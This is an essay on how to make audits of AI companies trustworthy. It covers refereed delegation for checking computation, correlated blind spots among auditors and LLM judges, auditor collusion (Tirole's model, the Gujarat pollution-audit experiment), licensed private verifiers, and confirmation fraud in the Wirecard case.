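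For now, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and enclaves or sampling for a constant stream of requests. Enclaves aren't available everywhere, though. Song notes that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

AI companies may adopt enclaves for reasons other than auditing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research aimed at protecting model weights and users' data. An auditor could use such enclaves if the company let the auditor inspect the code inside them and check its hash against the attestations.

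## Is one honest and competent auditor enough?

Auditors at AAL-3 assume that at least one of them is honest and competent, which is a much weaker assumption than an honest majority. If a company bribes eight of the nine firms that examine it, the ninth can still expose a false report, as long as others can check its evidence and nobody can stop it from publishing. For disputes about calculations, computer scientists have proved that one honest party is enough.

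### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose somebody with a weak computer pays several servers to run the same long program. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum show in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) how this client can find the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), calls the method refereed delegation because the client acts as a referee between servers that disagree.

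For example, two servers add the numbers from 1 to 8 in order. Server A reports 36 and server B reports 40. The referee asks both for their running totals at a few points:

- After four numbers, both have 10.
- After six numbers, A has 21 and B has 25.
- After five numbers, A has 15 and B has 19.

The servers agreed before the fifth addition and disagreed after it. The fifth number is 5, so the referee adds 5 to 10, gets 15 and rejects B's answer. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so a program with a million steps takes about 20 questions and one with a trillion takes about 40. The servers send commitments to their intermediate results, which stops them from changing those results later.

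The number of servers on each side makes no difference. If eight servers had reported 40 and only A had reported 36, the referee would still have accepted 36. *VerSum* (Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) points out that the method works even if all the dishonest servers cooperate. It also protects against false accusations, because a server that disputes a correct answer loses when the referee checks the step.

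Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapt the method to machine learning. Two or more parties carry out the same training run and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. If two of them end up with different models, the referee settles the dispute in two phases:

1. Both parties send hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first one that differs, and the parties repeat the stretch just before it with 20 new checkpoints. In a run of 8,000 training steps, three rounds are enough to reach a single step.
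2. Both parties send a hash for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.

If the parties used different operations, the referee checks which one belongs in the agreed model. If they used different inputs, a Merkle proof shows which input matches the last state they agreed on. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints per round, the parties repeat less than 6% of the training.

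All this requires honest parties to get identical results, but different chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that keeps the order the same. The software made training a model with 1 billion parameters take 67% longer on one type of GPU and 374% longer on another. So far it works only on single GPUs and in one number format, so it isn't ready for the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips.

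*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach from calculations to judging the quality of models that the referee can only query.

Two audit firms could settle a dispute over compute accounting in a similar way. Suppose both have the same list of 100,000 jobs, but one firm counts 6 million chip-hours of training and the other counts 7.5 million. They can compare totals by month, then by week and by day, until they find a job that one firm classed as customer traffic and the other as training. A regulator then examines that job instead of the whole list, and the firms repeat the search if their totals still differ.

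### When readers need a majority

Some disagreements can't be reduced to a step that a referee can check. Three auditors may read the same minutes, interview the same people, and still disagree about whether a company's board took a safety warning seriously. A reader who can't settle the question has to go by the majority opinion, which is reliable only if most of the auditors are honest.

If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of being dishonest, a group of three has a 99.2% chance of including at least one honest auditor but only an 89.6% chance of having an honest majority. For a group of five, the chances are 99.97% and 94.2%. Checkable evidence, which lets one honest auditor be enough, therefore helps more here than adding two auditors and relying on a majority.

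Honest auditors can also be wrong. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows, if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If each auditor is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three auditors and 90% with nine.

A regulator could instead let any single objection block a clean report. But if nobody can check the objections, this produces many false alarms. If five auditors each wrongly and independently object to 2% of innocent companies, 9.6% of those companies will face at least one objection.

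### When one honest auditor can't expose a false report

In refereed delegation, the client supplies the program and its inputs, but in an audit, the company supplies much of the evidence. Suppose the company had changed the fifth number in the earlier example from 5 to 9 before giving the list to both servers. Both would have reported 40, and there would have been no dispute to settle. Similarly, ten honest firms that read the same falsified job log will reach the same wrong conclusion.

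Arun and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If all the parties return the same wrong model, the referee accepts it. If they are all dishonest but return different models, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong model. Arun and colleagues also warn that parties who rent the same data centre could suffer the same fault without colluding.

The guarantee also requires the honest party to carry out the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting when no single firm has all the necessary expertise, and they would let companies show some secrets to only part of the audit team. These arrangements are sensible, but they can leave nobody with a full view. Suppose five firms each inspect one of a company's five clusters, and only one firm is honest. If a violation occurs in a randomly chosen cluster, there is a 20% chance that the honest firm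 inspects that cluster. Having two firms inspect each cluster doubles this to 40%, but a company that knows which firm is honest can put the violation in a cluster that firm doesn't inspect.

Some violations show up only in the total. A training run split between three sites can stay below the threshold at each site, as can one split between audit periods, so somebody has to add up the teams' figures.

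An honest auditor who finds a violation also has to be able to report it. Brundage and colleagues write that AI companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The contracts are usually custom-written, and the public rarely sees their terms. In a consortium with one joint report, the lead firm might also leave out another auditor's objection. Letting that auditor publish the objection without the evidence is of limited use, because readers can't tell which of the two conflicting claims is right. The auditor at least needs to be able to show the evidence to a referee, such as a regulator.

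Finally, the same auditor has to be both honest and competent. A panel of one honest beginner and two dishonest experts fails this condition because no member has both qualities. An honest server in refereed delegation runs the program correctly, but an honest auditor may overlook a violation, and so may every colleague with the same training and tools.

### The mathematics of shared blind spots

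Adding auditors helps a lot if they overlook different things, but little if they overlook the same things. The correlation ρ between two auditors' mistakes is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the auditors always miss the same violations.

Averaging n independent opinions divides the variance, a measure of random error, by n. If every pair of opinions has correlation ρ, the variance falls only as much as it would with

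effective number of auditors = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Auditors | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent auditors.

This formula is about averages. To know whether at least one auditor will notice a violation, a reader needs the chance that all of them miss it. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate this chance with an engineering model of common-cause failure. Let γ be the chance that something makes every auditor miss the violation, such as a falsified feed. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability q. Then

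chance that a violation escapes k auditors = γ + (1 − γ)q^k.

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the total never falls below γ.

For example, suppose 100 companies each hide a violation, and four of them have falsified the only feed that the auditors read. Each auditor also misses 6 of the other 96 violations, so q is 6.25%. One auditor therefore misses 10 violations. Two auditors both miss an average of 4.4, and even 20 auditors would all miss the 4 at the companies that falsified the feed. If the second auditor had a separate feed and missed 10 violations independently of the first, the two would both miss an average of only 1.

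The difference also affects how much a clean report lowers the chance of a violation. If that chance is 10% before the audit, a clean report lowers it to 1.1% with one auditor, 0.48% with two who share the feed, and 0.11% with two independent auditors. Adding more auditors on the shared feed can't bring it below 0.44%. If all the auditors rely on the company's monitoring, γ is at least c, the chance that a violator has compromised the monitoring, so hiring more auditors doesn't remove the limit that c places on the strength of a clean report.

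### Programs and AI judges that fail together

The best-known experiment on shared mistakes comes from software engineering. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. With independent failures, engineers could have made a very reliable system by running several programs and taking a vote.

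Later theorists explained that this can happen without any shared code because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a program fails on 1% of easy inputs and 19% of hard ones, and half of the inputs are hard, so it fails on 10% overall. If two such programs fail independently at each level of difficulty, both will fail on 1.8% of inputs, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent overall. Auditors probably also tend to miss the same violations when a company has hidden them well.

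Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives more detailed figures for AI judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

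Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, but the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli found similar results on two other sets of sentences and on a test of which of two AI replies is better. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent judges.

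Better ways of combining the votes didn't help much. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the level predicted for independent judges. *CARE* attributes correlated errors partly to shared preferences, such as a preference for wordy answers, and warns that a majority vote can amplify them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that wrongly assuming independence can, in some cases, leave a constant share of errors however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance.

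### Is there really a floor?

Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's panel to estimate γ for AI auditors from different vendors. They round the panel's value to two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each auditor misses 10% of violations, their model gives a γ of 4.6%, so nearly half of an auditor's misses would be common-cause failures. In a safety standard for electronic systems, the expected share is 0.5% to 5% for diverse components.

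They describe this transfer from judges to auditors as indicative, since labelling sentences isn't the same as auditing. They also credit Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, with a more basic objection. A correlation between pairs shows how often two auditors miss the same violation, but not how often three or nine do. The data might reflect a fixed floor of violations that every auditor misses, or violations whose difficulty varies gradually. The table compares these two explanations with the case where auditors miss violations independently.

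| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a fixed floor | All miss, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns match for one and two auditors, so pairwise data can't distinguish between the columns. So 4.6% is only the highest floor that fits the data, and the true floor could be zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and say that measuring the floor would take panels of at least three auditors.

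Kohli's panel had nine judges, and the paper reports how often all nine were right or all nine were wrong. If the judges are treated as interchangeable, both models can be fitted to their average error rate of 32% and their correlation of 0.391.

| Out of 1,000 items | Independent errors | Fixed floor | Varying difficulty | Kohli's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine wrong | Fewer than 1 | 158 | 47 | 51 |
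| All nine right | 29 | 116 | 288 | 290 |

Varying difficulty fits these counts far better than a fixed floor, which supports Toeda's objection. A small floor might still exist, and the result applies to only one panel and one task. The result also doesn't make large panels a good solution, because under the varying-difficulty model, doubling the panel to 18 judges would only cut the number of items every judge gets wrong from 47 to about 24.

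The right model probably depends on why the auditors fail. If violations are hard to spot, another auditor sometimes catches what the others missed. But the chance of missing a violation does have a floor that more auditors can't lower when they all read the same falsified feed, because the evidence never reaches any of them.

Planted violations could show which model fits a real panel. If each auditor misses 10% and the correlation is 0.44, telling the two models apart would take roughly 1,900 planted violations with three auditors, but only about 190 with nine. As with other planted tests, the results would provide little evidence about a company that falsifies the feed itself.

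### Which differences between auditors help?

A separate data path is the most effective protection against compromised monitoring. If one auditor reads the company's job log and another gets electricity readings directly from the supplier, a falsified log can't mislead both in the same way. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that even simple programs that check records against fixed rules need a separate data path. Such a program shares no AI model with the company, but if it reads the records through the same faulty connection, it is exposed to the same fault.

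Using different methods helps when auditors have true evidence but overlook something in it. One team could rerun part of a training job while another interviews the engineers who ran it. A fixed-rule program can also catch errors that several AI auditors would all miss, if someone has written a rule for them. Knight and Leveson's programs shared only a specification, so auditors who work separately from the same checklist may still fail together. Adding people to a panel of AI judges might help too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

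Using models from different companies seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent judges, less than the original nine were worth.

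Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a larger benefit from using a different vendor's model. Their values correspond to correlations of about 0.68 for two versions of one model and 0.44 for models from different vendors. Kohli had only two same-family pairs, so the evidence against this assumption is thin, but nobody has yet measured the larger benefit in an audit. An auditor who uses exactly the same model as the company is a clearer problem, because the auditor's copy is likely to have the same weaknesses.

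A different employer mainly protects against suppressed findings, and against firms whose [incentives](#) make them dishonest.

An honest auditor can still share the blind spots of the AI it audits. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside firm that uses the company's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of the faults that the company's AI missed. An in-house team that uses other vendors' models and fixed-rule checks finds and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under more cautious assumptions. Both results are for the type of fault that each team handles worst. They also assume, among other values, that the in-house team reports 60% of what it finds and the outside firm 90%. If managers suppressed more than about nine in ten of the in-house team's findings, the outside firm would do better.

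## When do auditors collude with the companies they audit?

An AI company could pay an auditor $5 million to leave an undisclosed training run out of the audit report. Most pressure on auditors is probably milder. For example, an audit firm might earn $4 million of its $10 million annual revenue from one AI company. If its staff find a serious weakness there, they might describe it as minor because they expect the company to hire a competitor otherwise. Nobody would have offered or agreed to anything, but the report would still be false. Other cases fall in between, such as when a consulting contract depends on good relations or the company hints to the lead auditor about a job.

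Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

### A supervisor who can hide what it finds

The standard economic model of auditor collusion comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published as a journal article in 1986. In the model, a principal who wants to know what an agent is doing but can't see it hires a supervisor who can. In an AI audit, the principal might be a government, the supervisor an auditor and the agent an AI company.

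In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal, who can't check it before paying. If the principal can see all payments, a simple solution is to pay the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and to pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Suppose each reported fault costs the worker $100. The engineer loses nothing by leaving one out, so any secret payment below $100 benefits them both. Changing the engineer's salary doesn't help, because the two can always choose the report that earns them the most in total and split the money. In this example the principal learns nothing from the engineer, whatever it pays, and would do better not to hire one.

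The result is so extreme because the principal has no other evidence about the parts. If faults come to light later, the principal can tie the engineer's pay to them. A second inspector can also supply evidence. *A theory of informative red tape* lists several extensions of the model, including one from 1993 in which Kofman and Lawarrée added an external auditor to check the internal one.

Tirole also asks how the two parties enforce a secret deal that they can't take to court. A long relationship helps, because each can return the other's favours over time. He suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. It is also an argument for rotation, where companies must change auditors every few years.

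*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes misreporting what an inspection found from taking money not to inspect. An AI auditor paid not to inspect would never ask for the records of one cluster. This is harder to prove than misreporting, because the auditor can claim to have overlooked the cluster.

### When does collusion pay?

Suppose a false clean report is worth G to the company, and the company pays the auditor b for it. A back-check exposes the deal with probability s. The company then pays a penalty C and the auditor pays a penalty A. On average,

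company's profit = G − b − sC

auditor's profit = b − sA.

The payment b cancels out when the two are added:

joint profit = G − s(C + A).

A payment can leave both sides better off if and only if their joint profit from collusion is positive. There is no joint profit when s times the combined penalties is at least G.

If collusion gains the company $50 million (G) and has a 10% chance of being exposed (s), the combined penalties must exceed $500 million to make it unprofitable. If they are only $220 million, with $20 million of that falling on the auditor, the expected joint profit is $28 million, and any payment from the company to the auditor between $2 million and $30 million leaves both better off on average. If exposure also took away the company's $50 million gain, the threshold would fall to $450 million.

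Better back-checks reduce the penalties needed. At s = 50%, $100 million is enough. But s is the chance that a back-check happens multiplied by the chance that it finds the violation, so checking one audit in five and finding half of the hidden violations makes s only 10%. If the back-checkers read the same falsified job log as the auditor, s is close to zero and no realistic penalty is large enough.

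The condition assumes that both sides care only about money, but some auditors would refuse any bribe, and some companies wouldn't risk offering one. The condition also covers only deals in which money can change hands. An auditor who goes easy on a client for fear of losing it acts alone, so a penalty on the company doesn't affect the auditor's decision. If the client is worth $5 million in future profit and s is 10%, the auditor's own penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter this.

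### Why penalties and reputation may be too weak

An audit firm worth $20 million can't pay a $50 million penalty. Lawyers and economists call this limited liability. If the firm has a 10% chance of being penalized for colluding (s = 10%), it loses at most $2 million in penalties on average, however large the penalty is.

When an auditor and an AI company share the profit from collusion, only their total penalty matters, so a regulator could put most of it on the company. This would deter bribery if the law allowed such a large fine and the regulator could prove that the company took part. It wouldn't help when the auditor softens a report without being asked. Actual fines can also be small. The policy analyst Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. A one-in-ten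 chance of that fine costs a firm $74,500 on average.

Losing future business can add to an auditor's penalty for colluding. A firm that makes $5 million a year and discounts future income at 10% a year has about $50 million to lose. If it expects to lose this only in ten years, that is equivalent to losing about $19 million today, and a 10% chance of that loss is equivalent to less than $2 million. Clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. But Scholl writes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The same would probably happen with AI, where a regulator might have nobody to replace a firm it had banned. A reputation for leniency can also attract companies that want a clean report.

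Shen and colleagues avoid the problem of limited liability by collecting the penalty in advance. In their system for vetting the skills that AI agents load, each auditor deposits a stake and loses it if a later review overturns their vote. They report stable accuracy with 20% to 40% of the auditors colluding, but they assume an honest majority, weighted by reputation. Auditors can also lose their stake for voting against the consensus, which could punish the only honest auditor on a corrupt panel. The deposit also limits how large the penalty can be, since few audit firms could put up $50 million.

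### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which changed this system for a random half of the plants.

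The old system already had safeguards. Auditors needed suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the cost of the measurements alone. Auditors had apparently skipped many of the measurements, which looks like Bac and Kucuksenel's second kind of collusion.

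The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the average cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges couldn't audit the same plants themselves.
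- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of them, without the auditors expecting it, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
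|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Auditors' average reading compared with back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though some misreporting remained.

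Some firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more violations under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the difference. Changing the incentives was enough to change most of the reports in Gujarat. This is also evidence against the more pessimistic theory, argued by Bazerman and co-authors, that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

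About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The worst polluters reduced their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

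Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have worked without back-checks. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires supports this view, because higher wages reduced corruption there only when audits were reasonably likely.

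The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What would work with a few AI companies?

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, but there are only a few leading AI companies and few firms that could audit them.

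Payment from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay a levy to a regulator, which would pay the auditors. The fee would have to cover a thorough audit, or auditors would again save money by not checking. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, though they don't choose one in their summary.

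Random assignment would be weaker with few qualified audit firms. If there are only three, a company has a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient, and some firms may have conflicts of interest. But the company still couldn't dismiss a strict auditor, which is the main benefit. New auditors also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such cases. This conflicts with Tirole's argument for short relationships, so a non-renewable term of perhaps three years might be a reasonable compromise.

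Rotating auditors is not enough while companies choose them. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread misreporting, because an auditor who loses one client can use a reputation for leniency to win the next. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors in the debate before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but it wasn't adopted.

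Back-checks need more adjustment, because with five audits a year, checking 20% of them means repeating only one. Back-checkers could instead sample the claims within each audit. If an audit contains 50 claims and they recheck ten at random, they have a 20% chance of catching a single false claim, and a 69% chance of catching at least one if there are five. They would also need saved logs and copies of the models, because an AI system may have changed completely since the audit. A government institute or a university team that doesn't compete for audits could do the back-checks, much like the engineering colleges in Gujarat.

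Paying auditors for accuracy suits anything a second team can remeasure, such as chip-hours or refusal rates. It is less suitable for opinions about a company's safety culture, where it might reward auditors for guessing what the second team will think.

### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market for AI auditing in 2023, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, has proposed another version. In Scholl's summary, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private organisations to check whether AI companies meet them. Companies that choose to take part get partial protection from liability once one of these organisations certifies them. An organisation can lose its licence if it fails to ensure that companies meet the standards.

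Supporters expect competition to produce better ways of measuring safety. Freedman also argues that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator can impose meaningful penalties. Scholl finds that verifiers in Fathom's version lack this power and can only refuse certification, which loses them the client.

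Scholl compares these verifiers to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. If one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval too, but a strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

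Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. Griffin and Tang found that one credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan packages more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

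In the collusion condition, liability protection increases G, because a certificate is worth more to a company if it also limits lawsuits. The threat of losing a licence increases the verifier's penalty, but only if the government can discover bad certificates and has other verifiers to turn to. Scholl adds that customers may not insist on strict verifiers. Building buyers want their buildings to be fireproof, but some AI buyers may prefer new features to safety because other people bear part of the risk.

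Regulators could prevent such shopping by assigning verifiers at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. It would if every verifier got the same amount of work regardless of quality, but a regulator could instead run a weighted lottery that gives more assignments to verifiers that do well in back-checks. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator rather than the companies.

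Verifiers also have to stay vigilant when they rarely find anything. Becker's economic theory of crime helps explain why this is difficult. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply it to a pair of AI models, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to check the answers. The checker earns a reward for each error it catches and pays a cost for each check. In equilibrium,

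frequency of checks = gain from cheating / penalty for cheating

share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

If a company gains $50 million by cheating and faces a $500 million penalty if caught, the checker checks 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty halves this to 5%. It doesn't make companies more honest, because the share that comply depends only on the checker's rewards and costs. If a catch is worth $10 million, a check costs $1 million and a false alarm costs $2 million, 75% of companies comply whatever the penalty is. When companies behave better, the checker checks less, which makes cheating attractive again.

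Real markets may never settle at this equilibrium, and Agarwal and colleagues find that it isn't generally stable even in their model. The problem also disappears if somebody else fixes the number of checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Bova, Di Stefano and Han reached a related conclusion in a 2023 model of markets for AI regulators. They warn against paying private regulators only for the violations they catch, because companies adapt to how hard the regulators look. They recommend paying regulators unless it turns out that they missed something they should have found.

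### Honest but incompetent auditors

An honest auditor can also sign a false clean report by mistake, so heavy penalties for every false report would hit honest firms too. Suppose one company in ten has a violation, an honest auditor misses 10% of violations, and a back-check exposes 10% of those misses. A $500 million penalty for each exposed miss would then cost the auditor an average of $500,000 per audit, and good firms might refuse the work. It makes more sense to reserve the largest penalties for deliberate or reckless false reports and to deal with incompetence in other ways.

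Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialities. An auditor might then qualify to test models for dangerous capabilities but not to examine a data centre. Accreditation shows that auditors have certain skills, but not that they will use them. Gujarat's auditors had the required qualifications and still filed false reports.

Test cases with known answers measure skill more directly. An examiner could give auditors a job log with a disguised training run in it, or a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour. Suppose the test has 20 cases and the pass mark is 18. An auditor who finds 95% of violations passes 92% of the time, while one who finds 70% passes only 3.5% of the time. Auditors who know they are being tested will be more careful, so examiners should also hide some cases in real audits. The cases must change regularly,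 or auditors will learn to recognise them.

Somebody also has to inspect the auditors' ordinary work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. If most of that money came from AI companies, the inspectors would depend on the same companies as the auditors.

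The direction of an auditor's mistakes can help inspectors tell incompetence from bias. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour the company and sometimes count against it. If an inspector finds ten mistakes in the auditor's chip-hour figures, and honest mistakes are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten would favour the company is only about one in 1,000. Such a result still doesn't prove bribery, since an auditor who copied the company's figures without checking them would make the same mistakes.

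## What if the audited parties collude with each other?

An honest auditor can still wrongly issue a clean report if the parties they compare have agreed on their answers. Auditors compare parties because they can rarely watch events themselves. They might check an AI lab's compute accounting against its cloud provider's bills, or one company's safety practices against those of its rivals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against industry best practices, as well as regulations and the companies' own policies.

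Matching answers are evidence only if the parties didn't agree on them beforehand.

### What a second ledger is worth

Suppose a lab rents all its chips from one cloud provider, and an auditor wants to know whether the lab carried out an undisclosed training run. The lab and the provider each keep a ledger of jobs. If each ledger has a 5% chance of omitting such a run by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, both will omit it only 0.25% of the time (5% × 5%). But if the lab and the provider have agreed to leave the run out, neither ledger will ever show it.

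The table assumes a 10% chance of a hidden run before the audit and no false alarms.

| Evidence | Chance that a hidden run appears in no ledger | Chance of a hidden run after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| One honest ledger | 5% | 0.55% |
| Two ledgers, no collusion | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| Two ledgers, 5% of violators collude | 5.2% | 0.58% |
| Two ledgers, half of violators collude | 50.1% | 5.3% |
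| Two ledgers, all violators collude | 100% | 10% |

A 5% chance of collusion cancels the whole benefit of the second ledger. As with compromised monitoring, the relevant rate is the rate of collusion among violators.

Parties that collude carelessly may report figures that match too closely. If each ledger measures monthly use with a standard error of 0.3 million chip-hours, honest totals will come within 0.01 million of each other only about 2% of the time. The chance of this happening three months in a row is less than one in 100,000. It is more likely that the parties coordinated or that one copied the other's figures.

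### Suppliers who confirm a false account

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing from trust accounts in Asia, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. Its auditors had asked outsiders to confirm that the money existed, including Citadelle, an accounting and auditing company in Singapore that supposedly held Wirecard's money in escrow.

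Singapore Law Watch's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* describes how one set of confirmations came about. In February 2016 the audit firm EY asked Citadelle to confirm the balances. The next month R Shanmugaratnam, a director of Citadelle, received draft wording from Jan Marsalek, a Wirecard executive. Shanmugaratnam copied it onto Citadelle's letterhead and emailed EY three letters, each describing an account that held between €30 million and more than €66 million.

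Shanmugaratnam issued 13 such letters between 2016 and 2018, claiming that Citadelle held over €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). A court sentenced him to ten years in prison and James O'Sullivan, a businessman who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half years. Both men said they would appeal. The court found that Shanmugaratnam wrote the letters to keep his business relationship with O'Sullivan and two Wirecard executives. An auditor might similarly soften a report to keep a client.

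EY had written to Citadelle and received the answers directly. This protects against a client who intercepts or rewrites a reply, but not against a respondent who lies. An auditor could have asked for something harder to fake, such as a transfer of part of the money to an account the auditor chose. In an audit of computing power, the auditor could ask to run a test job at a time they choose on chips that both ledgers list as idle.

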